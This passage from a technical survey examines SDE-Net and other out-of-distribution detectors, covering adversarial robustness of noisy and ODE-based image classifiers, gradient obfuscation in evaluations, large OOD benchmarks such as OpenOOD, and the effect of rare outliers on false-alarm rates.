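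The stratospheric warmings would be a good natural test of out-of-distribution detection, since nobody designed them to suit a model. One could compute the AUROC of g_e for distinguishing days during a warming from ordinary winter days. The result would be imprecise, however, because the ten test years contain only about six warmings, and the days within one warming are too similar to count as independent examples.

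## Tests under adversarial attack

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network misjudge it. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a photographed 3 so little that a person still reads a 3, but the classifier is almost certain it is an 8. In the earlier tests, nobody had searched for outliers that would get past the detector.

Noise might help against an attack by keeping the prediction correct, or by making a wrong prediction more uncertain, which would reveal the attack. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other, so each needs its own metric. Accuracy on attacked images measures the first, and the AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones measures the second.

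Most attacks in these tests use the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would affect the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, which usually makes it much stronger, and keeps the total change within a set limit.

### Noise as a stabiliser

A year before SDE-Net, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, argued that noise can stop a small change to the input from growing as it passes through a neural ODE. Their simplest example is

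dx = x dt + σx dW

Without noise, a gap of ε between two starting states grows to ε·exp(t). If both states follow the same Brownian path, the noise changes this to

gap = ε · exp((1 − σ²/2)t + σW_t)

The published formula has σ² where it should have σ²/2. The typical size of W_t grows only with the square root of time, so in the long run the gap shrinks to zero if σ² > 2. Liu and colleagues extend this to any drift with Lipschitz constant L. With noise equal to σ times the state, the gap almost surely shrinks exponentially when σ² > 2L.

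This result is weaker support for robustness than it may appear, because it describes the long run, while a network stops at a fixed depth. It also describes typical paths rather than the average over all paths. With σ = 2.8, a value from the paper's simulation, the median gap at t = 1 is only 0.05ε, but the average gap is still 2.7ε, the same as without noise, because the gap grows enormously on a few paths.

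The theorem also holds for any two starting states, however far apart. Noise strong enough to guarantee that an attacked 3 converges to a clean 3 would also make a clean 3 converge to a clean 8, so the classifier could no longer tell 3s from 8s. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very strong noise would remove useful features.

The argument does not apply to SDE-Net. Its noise does not depend on the current state, so if two images have the same g and the same Brownian path, the noise cancels out of the difference between their states.

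Liu and colleagues compared a neural ODE with several noisy versions. The noisy version that did best on clean CIFAR-10 images had noise proportional to the drift, which imitates dropout. The table compares its accuracy with the neural ODE's on clean and corrupted images, including images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test images | Neural ODE | With noise | Difference in points |
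|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.6% | 84.6% | +2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, mildest corruption | 75.9% | 79.1% | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, most severe corruption | 53.0% | 56.0% | +3.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 45.2% | 47.8% | +2.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, mildest corruption | 23.0% | 23.8% | +0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, most severe corruption | 9.9% | 9.4% | −0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the advantage was already present on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it disappeared as corruption became more severe. The noise therefore seems to have made the classifier better in general, perhaps by reducing overfitting, without making it much more resistant to corruption.

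Under PGD, the noisy networks were more accurate than the neural ODE on all three datasets tested, and dropout-like noise worked better than noise proportional to the state. The theorem covers only noise proportional to the state, so it cannot explain why dropout-like noise did better. Liu and colleagues do not mention averaging over the noise when computing the attack, so their attack may have been weaker against the noisy networks than against the neural ODE. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), repeats the claim of greater resistance to attack.

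### Uncertainty as an alarm

Kong and colleagues tested whether SDE-Net and its baselines, none of which had been trained on attacked images, could distinguish attacked images from clean ones. They do not specify the score they used, but it was presumably the confidence score, as in their OOD tests.

Against FGSM attacks, SDE-Net had about the same AUROC as p-SGLD and a higher AUROC than the other methods. On MNIST, every method approached 100% when the perturbation was large. On SVHN, SDE-Net did too, but the baselines stayed at about 90% even with a perturbation size of 1.

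If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 is the full range from black to white. Anyone could see that something was wrong with a house number altered this much. The image is closer to the very noisy images that the diffusion net g learned to flag. The result for changes this large is therefore better evidence that the model detects OOD inputs than that it resists subtle attacks.

PGD gave a less favourable result. On MNIST, the AUROC of every baseline fell below 70% after 60 iterations, while SDE-Net's was still above 80% after 100. Even so, SDE-Net would rank the attacked digit as more familiar than the clean one in up to a fifth of random pairs of attacked and clean digits. On SVHN, SDE-Net and every baseline except the deep ensemble quickly became overconfident.

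Kong and colleagues suggest that the SVHN images are harder to protect because the data have more dimensions. Another possible explanation is that the attacked SVHN images are too close to clean ones for g to add much noise to them. On the same pixel scale, PGD could move an MNIST image by at most about 8.4 in Euclidean distance and an SVHN image by at most about 3.5, while the Gaussian noise used to train g moves them by about 56 and 111. The attacked SVHN images are therefore far closer to clean images than to the outliers in g's training.

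PGD can also defeat a confidence score without targeting it. The attack raises the loss on the correct class, which it can do by making the network very confident in a wrong class. An attacked image may then get a higher confidence score than a clean one.

### Why a noisy defence can look too strong

A gradient attack fails if its gradient points the wrong way, even when a small change to the input would succeed. Suppose the true slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is 1, but noise makes the slope measured in a single run vary with a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gives the wrong sign about 42% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then wrong only about 2% of the time. The noise therefore makes the attack require more computation without removing the network's weakness.

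The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many random runs, which is called expectation over transformation. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a randomised defence whose accuracy under PGD, at the larger limits on the change to the input, was about 19 points lower when the attack averaged 20 runs instead of 5. At the largest limit, going from 10 runs to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so even 20 may have been too few.

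Averaging also helps attackers who can only query a model and observe its output. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested such an attack, which succeeded almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence did better, but partly because its wider range of randomness takes more queries to average out.

Some networks without any noise also have misleading gradients. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built a neural ODE called SONet and proved that it was stable. They also put a single stable layer at the front of an ordinary ResNet. On CIFAR-10, both were more accurate under 20 steps of PGD than a ResNet trained on attacked images, though with 1,000 steps SONet fell behind it:

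| Accuracy | SONet | ResNet with stable first layer | ResNet trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.4% | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.6% | 62.4% | 45.2% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.3% | 55.4% | 44.7% |
| Gradient attack with another loss | 11.2% | 0% | 39.8% |
| Attack without gradients | 15.1% | 11.7% | 66.0% |

An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should normally do more damage. The last row shows that this was true for the ResNet trained on attacks, but the two stable networks were more accurate under PGD, even with 1,000 steps, than under the attack without gradients. Their gradients must have been misleading PGD.

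Huang and colleagues trace this to solvers with adaptive step sizes. A tiny change to the input can alter the steps, which disturbs the gradient. When they trained networks with fixed-step solvers instead, both the stable design and an ordinary neural ODE had 0% accuracy under PGD. Their stability theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it guarantees only that sufficiently small changes have small effects, and an attacker's changes may be larger.

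SDE-Net takes fixed Euler-Maruyama steps, so this problem should not affect its tests. But the 0% result also means that treating depth as continuous does not by itself protect a network. This contradicts *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), which claimed that neural ODEs were naturally more robust than networks trained on attacks.

### What later evaluations found

The methods most similar to SDE-Net that have been well studied under attack are purifiers based on image-generating diffusion models. They add noise to an image and then remove it in many random steps, which is meant to remove the attack as well. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, had an accuracy of 70.64% on attacked CIFAR-10 images in its original test. That test computed gradients with the adjoint method, the memory-saving technique for training neural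 ODEs, and these gradients can be inaccurate in practice.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports an accuracy of only 46.84% for DiffPure under PGD with averaging. It also finds that differentiating directly through the steps gives a stronger attack than the adjoint method. According to *ADBM* (2024), some of the improved tests were still too weak because they used too few iterations or too few random runs.

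Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of a purifier's apparent robustness comes from its randomness. They tested the same kind of purifier on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Treatment of the noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD without averaging | 71.9% |
| PGD with averaging | 59.3% |
| Same fixed noise in the attack and the test | 23.7% |

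Accuracy on clean images was about 86% with or without fixed noise. Liu and Wei argue that averaging is not enough, because the attack then targets the average network while each test image passes through one random version of the network. The best attacks on two random versions had a correlation of only 0.08.

The 23.7% figure measures how much protection is left without the randomness. It does not predict accuracy in use, because a real attacker usually cannot know the noise in advance. Researchers still disagree about which figure a fair test should report. The gap between the two figures may be smaller for SDE-Net, because its prediction is already an average of ten runs. An attack on the average network would therefore target nearly the same function that produces the prediction.

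More recent work addresses these problems better, though not always fully. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that tests easily overestimate the robustness of randomised defences. It tests its own network with longer attacks, a gradient-free attack and attacks made on a different network. The network's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 76.1%, but that attack averaged only five runs, and the results in *DRIFT* suggest that five may be too few.

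*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) tests a new stable neural ODE against an attacker with full access to it. But the five attacks it lists all rely on gradients, so they would not by themselves reveal the problem that Huang and colleagues found.

### A test that targets the detector

Kong and colleagues do not describe averaging over SDE-Net's noise or attacking its uncertainty estimate. They used PGD to cause wrong answers, and any effect on the confidence score was a side effect. A fair test of the uncertainty estimate would look for input changes that make the answer wrong while keeping the uncertainty low. No such test of SDE-Net appears to have been published.

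SDE-Net could be especially vulnerable to an attack on g, the network that controls its noise, because the noise does not protect g. SDE-Net computes g's output before the first random step, so an attacker who knew the weights could get its exact gradient without averaging over runs. If a small change to an outlier made g close to zero, the ten runs would agree and SDE-Net would behave like an ordinary neural ODE. The training of g does not rule out such changes, but experiments would be needed to show whether they exist for most outliers.

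Even without gradients, an attacker can get past the detector by trying many inputs. With MNIST as the familiar data, SDE-Net rejected 97.8% of house numbers in the ordinary OOD test, so about one in 45 gets through when a user meets them by accident. An attacker who can keep submitting house numbers needs only about 45 attempts, on average, to find one that passes.

A high AUROC on accidental outliers is no evidence of security against deliberate evasion, because an attacker chooses the input, while AUROC averages over inputs that were not selected to evade detection. Using SDE-Net for security would require separate results for attacks on its predictions and on its out-of-distribution detection. These tests would need to average over enough samples of the noise and include at least one attack that does not rely on gradients.

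Some randomised methods have robustness guarantees as well as test results. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over Gaussian noise, gives a probabilistic guarantee that the predicted class stays the same under all input changes up to a certain size (*Faults That Fortify*, 2026). SDE-Net has no comparable guarantee, and one of this kind would not show that the network reports high uncertainty when it should.

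## Large benchmarks of confidence-based detection

Detectors also miss many outliers that were not designed to deceive them. Benchmarks that run dozens of detectors on the same images give the best evidence of how many they miss. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on four datasets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

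None of these methods uses a stochastic differential equation (SDE). The main results include no deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or Bayesian network, so they cannot show whether disagreement between random predictions is a better warning than low confidence. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension of the benchmark to models that link images with text, but the detectors it names are not SDE methods either. Surveys do cover SDE methods. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats them as one of five families of methods for graphs and gives GNSD as an example, but a survey cannot replace testing methods on a shared benchmark.

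They are probably absent for practical reasons. Most detectors in OpenOOD compute a score from an already trained classifier, whereas SDE-Net replaces the classifier and needs its own training. That training would take a lot of computation on ImageNet-1K, where Zhang and colleagues left out several other training methods for lack of computing power. It would take much less on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark uses an 18-layer ResNet trained for 100 epochs. Testing SDE-Net there would also settle a doubt about its noise caps, because OpenOOD selects such settings on validation outliers whose classes do not appear in the test.

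For now, the large benchmarks provide indirect evidence about SDE-Net. OpenOOD covers both the confidence score used in SDE-Net's image tests and the training with outliers that gave SDE-Net its advantage.

### New classes, far and near

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Zhang and colleagues count digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD, and photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this division, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The lower near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore follow partly from the grouping, since "near" there partly means "hard to detect".

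The table gives the AUROC for several types of detector. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the closest class average, adjusted for how widely each feature varies. The relative version subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to similar training images, and ASH simplifies the network's last features before computing an energy-style score. Outlier exposure here uses a separate set of real photographs as training outliers.

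| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
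| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 89.0% | – | – |

No detector is best on every dataset, and ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-10. The plain confidence score is hard to beat on near outliers. Seven years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it, ASH improved on it by only about 2 points on ImageNet-1K, compared with more than 10 points on far outliers. Training the classifier on randomly distorted images helped more, and raised ASH's result on near outliers to 82.2%.

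Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 7 points for near outliers and 5 for far ones. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC by 1.5 points for near outliers and lowered it by about a point for far ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. They report no results for methods trained with outliers on ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

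These results are a reason for caution about SDE-Net. Its lead in separating house numbers from photographs is a far-OOD result on small images, a setting where outlier exposure also helps a great deal. It is not known whether a diffusion net would keep its advantage with a thousand classes.

More recent detectors score almost perfectly on some far-OOD tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100% for MNIST digits but 91.8% for CIFAR-100 photographs, using a detector based on CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. A high score for telling digits from photographs therefore no longer distinguishes a good detector from an average one.

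Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a much harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The new study re-examined these and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled "electric ray". The study combined eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors, none of them an SDE method. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination accepted 64.4% of the outliers. Vision-language models did better in some configurations, but none accepted fewer than 51%.

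These images are harder to detect than those of a typical unknown object because people once mistook each of them for a familiar class. ImageNet's training images were collected in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so a classifier may have trained on barbs labelled as rays. If so, a barb is a familiar input even though its class is new, and a detector that accepts it has not misjudged the training distribution.

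### Familiar classes under changed conditions

In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, a detector should accept altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, and still reject new classes. To the test images that should be accepted, they added corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions, and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes.

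Most detectors did far worse. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far ones. The method with the smallest drop, which first sorts classes into broader groups, fell from 72.9% to 66.2% on near outliers. The best result on near outliers, from a classifier trained on distorted images, was only 69.7%. Low confidence is therefore a poor sign of a new class when the conditions also change.

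In one of SDE-Net's tests, where the familiar data are handwritten digits, Kong and colleagues reward a model for rejecting house numbers, but a full-spectrum test would reward it for accepting them as familiar digits in a new style. SDE-Net could also raise many unwanted alarms on a grainy camera feed, because the diffusion net's loss doesn't train it to treat mildly noisy images as familiar.

Training with outliers can also make the classifier less robust. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure. It detected most new classes better than an ordinary ResNet, but its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. SDE-Net might avoid part of this drop because its task loss never includes the outliers, but nobody appears to have tested this.

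A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept every familiar image, but the ImageNet-1K classifier labels only 54% of the full-spectrum familiar images correctly, so almost half of the accepted images would have wrong labels. A good outlier detector may still miss these misclassified images. ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing the energy score, beats the confidence score by more than 8 points on far outliers in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test. But it did worse than the confidence score in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, which evaluates the detection of outliers and misclassified images together.

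### Large pretrained models

Larger models with broader training data usually make better detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, which learns image features from a huge set of unlabelled photographs, by training a single classification layer on top of it. It beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size on both near and far outliers, with and without changed conditions. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier only on far outliers. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two detectors improved when their features came from larger models.

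Progress on near outliers is slow, however. In the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a model with seven billion parameters accepted 64.4% of these outliers, while a standard 50-layer ResNet, which is far smaller, accepted 80.2%.

Rankings also change with the familiar data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 familiar datasets. At the usual 95% threshold, every detector accepted more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. Changing the underlying model but not the data also changed which detector was best in many cases.

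They trace this to two kinds of evidence in a model's raw outputs. The level is how strongly an image matches its best class, and the sharpness is how far that match stands out from the others. Softmax discards the level. For example, raw outputs of 10, 4 and 4 give the same top probability, 99.5%, as outputs of 6, 0 and 0, although the first image matches its best class much more strongly.

On a dataset of bird species, where the level carries most of the information, a softmax score accepted 23% of outliers and the largest raw output accepted 2%. On ImageNet, where one class name usually stands out, softmax scores did better. De la Jara and colleagues reduced such failures by ranking each image separately on its original score, level and sharpness, then using the lowest rank. This cut the average share of accepted outliers for one softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%.

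SDE-Net's averaged confidence score also does not reflect the overall level of the logits, because SDE-Net applies softmax to each run before averaging. If the noise is too weak to disturb an outlier's predictions, the score cannot use a low logit level to detect it.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

According to Li and colleagues, such failures are not a matter of imperfect scores. They argue that a classifier's features and uncertainty are the wrong evidence for deciding whether an input comes from a new distribution. Their argument has five steps:

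1. A classifier learns what separates its own classes and has no reason to learn anything else. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 54%.
2. Even where the features of outliers differ from familiar ones, the useful features depend on the outliers. When Li and colleagues used the test outliers to choose the best features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen for one set of outliers made the detection of other sets worse.
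3. Uncertainty about a label is not the same as unfamiliarity. An ImageNet photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp is familiar but has no single correct label. Standard uncertainty scores separated such multi-label photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.
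4. Epistemic uncertainty does not close this gap, because it concerns which weights are right. With enough familiar data, the posterior settles on one answer, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a test with three classes, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting outliers as training data increased, until it was close to an ordinary network.
5. Outliers in training help only if they resemble later ones. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

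They conclude that a better score or a larger model cannot fully fix a detector that relies on such a classifier. The same objection applies to density models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Whether an input is an outlier also depends on how probable it is under the outlier distribution, which a density model does not estimate.

Steps 1 and 3 convincingly describe what can go wrong, and the dog experiment shows it happening. Step 3 also applies to the averaged confidence score that Kong and colleagues used for images.

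The objection applies less to SDE-Net than to a plain classifier, because SDE-Net's diffusion net trains on outliers. Step 4 does not apply, since the network's noise need not shrink as familiar data accumulate. But step 1 applies to the features that the diffusion net receives, and step 5 fairly describes the risk of using noisy copies as outliers.

### How much of the objection holds

The best reply to this argument is that a detector's score only has to correlate with unfamiliarity well enough to be useful. Label uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, but the two often rise together, and an AUROC of 95.7% on far outliers is useful even if the score measures label uncertainty. The argument shows that some errors are unavoidable, but experiments are needed to measure how many.

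Li and colleagues estimate that number with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of familiar images and test outliers. With the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was just over 5 points short of perfect on a difficult near-OOD set. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The result also suggests that the features of large models contain most of the information a detector needs. Existing detectors lack a way to identify which features to use, which is the problem in step 2.

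The claim about epistemic uncertainty holds only when familiar data determine all the weights. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and all n training inputs are (1, 0). The posterior variance of the prediction at an input (x₁, x₂) is then

x₁² / (1 + n) + x₂²

With 99 training inputs, the variance at (2, 0) is 0.04, and it approaches zero as data accumulate. This outlier differs from the training data only in a direction the model has learned, and Li and colleagues are right about such cases. At (1, 1), the variance stays above 1 however large n becomes, because the training data contain no information about w₂. In their test, Li and colleagues fitted a small linear layer to features from a trained ImageNet network, where a few thousand examples can determine nearly every weight that matters. Training data leave many more directions undetermined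 in large networks, so the members of an ensemble may still disagree on some outliers even after very long training.

Neither side of this debate has shown a reliable way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. OpenOOD gives each input a single score, so it does not test this separation. The multi-label photographs show that ordinary uncertainty scores mix the two, but Li and colleagues did not report whether a separate epistemic estimate would have stayed low on those photographs. A direct test would use both familiar images that people label differently and clear images of new classes. The aleatoric estimate should rise on the first group and the epistemic estimate on the second.

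Researchers have not settled how to define the types of uncertainty. In their survey of graph methods, Chen and colleagues class uncertainty from a shift in the data as epistemic, but add that more data or a larger model alone cannot reduce it. This fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty only if "more data" means more data from the old distribution rather than the new one.

### When the size of the error matters

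In weather forecasting or fluid dynamics, an input from a new distribution does no harm if the prediction is still accurate. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) therefore look for a score that tracks prediction error rather than how unfamiliar the input is.

They train a generative diffusion model, the type used to produce images, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. This model is separate from the network that makes the predictions. For a new input x with prediction ŷ, it estimates how probable the whole pair is:

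log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

The first term is low when the input is unusual, and the second is low when the prediction does not fit the input. A model that used only the input would give the same score to good and bad predictions for the same input.

Raonić and colleagues tested a diffusion model's probability estimates on simulated waves, fluid flow, satellite measurements of humidity and brain scans, and found that low probability correlated strongly with large prediction error. On the waves, the same diffusion model worked for four types of prediction network. They flagged a prediction if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a few training examples. This threshold was fairly stable with 32 examples but flagged too many inputs with four.

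This answers part of the objection well, because the score concerns what the user wants to know, but it does not remove the difficulty with density models. In the wave test, the flagged inputs were mostly rougher than the training data, with more fine detail, and rough waves are also harder to predict. A simple measure of roughness might therefore have shown some of the same correlation. Li and colleagues found that a large generative diffusion model could fail badly at detecting outliers among natural images. The link between low probability and large error thus needs testing in each application.

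In *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, Prakash and Klasky (2026) prefer an explicit measure of distance from the training data. They argue that Bayesian networks and ensembles mainly describe how predictions vary for a given input. Disagreement within an ensemble may increase with the error in some unfamiliar settings, but it does not measure how unfamiliar they are. Conformal prediction uses errors on calibration data to build intervals with guaranteed coverage, but the guarantee holds only if new data resemble the calibration data.

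Their alternative borrows from Gaussian processes, which estimate uncertainty from how similar a new input is to the training inputs. If an input resembles none of them, the variance stays close to its high starting value. The Brownian noise of Djeumou and colleagues behaves similarly, and their spring experiment showed that distance can overstate the error. A score that tracks error would be more useful in such cases, although a distance measure can give a warning before anyone knows how large the errors will be.

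### Most alarms are false when outliers are rare

Outliers make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of the inputs most users see. OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K has 45,000 in-distribution images and almost 55,000 outliers. In practice, outliers may be one input in a thousand, and at that rate most alarms from even a good detector are false.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and catches 87.5% of outliers, as SDE-Net did with house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, the expected numbers are:

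| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Outliers | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,082.5 | 94,917.5 |

Only 87.5 of about 5,080 alarms, or 1.7%, are real. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, finding one outlier takes almost an hour. With OpenOOD's mix of images, more than 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, although its AUROC would be unchanged.

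A flagged input is still about 17 times as likely to be an outlier as a random input, and only about one in 7,600 unflagged inputs is an outlier. Such a detector is useful if an alarm triggers a minor step, such as running a second, slower model, but much less so if every alarm stops a production line or calls a doctor.

The problem is worse for near outliers. The best supervised combination in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues caught only 35.6% of them. A detector with that rate would find about 36 of the 100 outliers among about 5,030 alarms, so 0.7% of its alarms would be real.

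A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually also misses more outliers. To catch 87.5 outliers and have at least half of its alarms be real, the detector could flag at most 87.5 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, or about 0.09%. Neither AUROC nor the usual 95% threshold shows whether a detector can do this. Benchmarks could report the share of outliers caught when only 0.1% of familiar inputs raise an alarm. That rate would produce 45 false alarms on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, enough for a rough estimate, but only ten on MNIST's 10,000 test digits.
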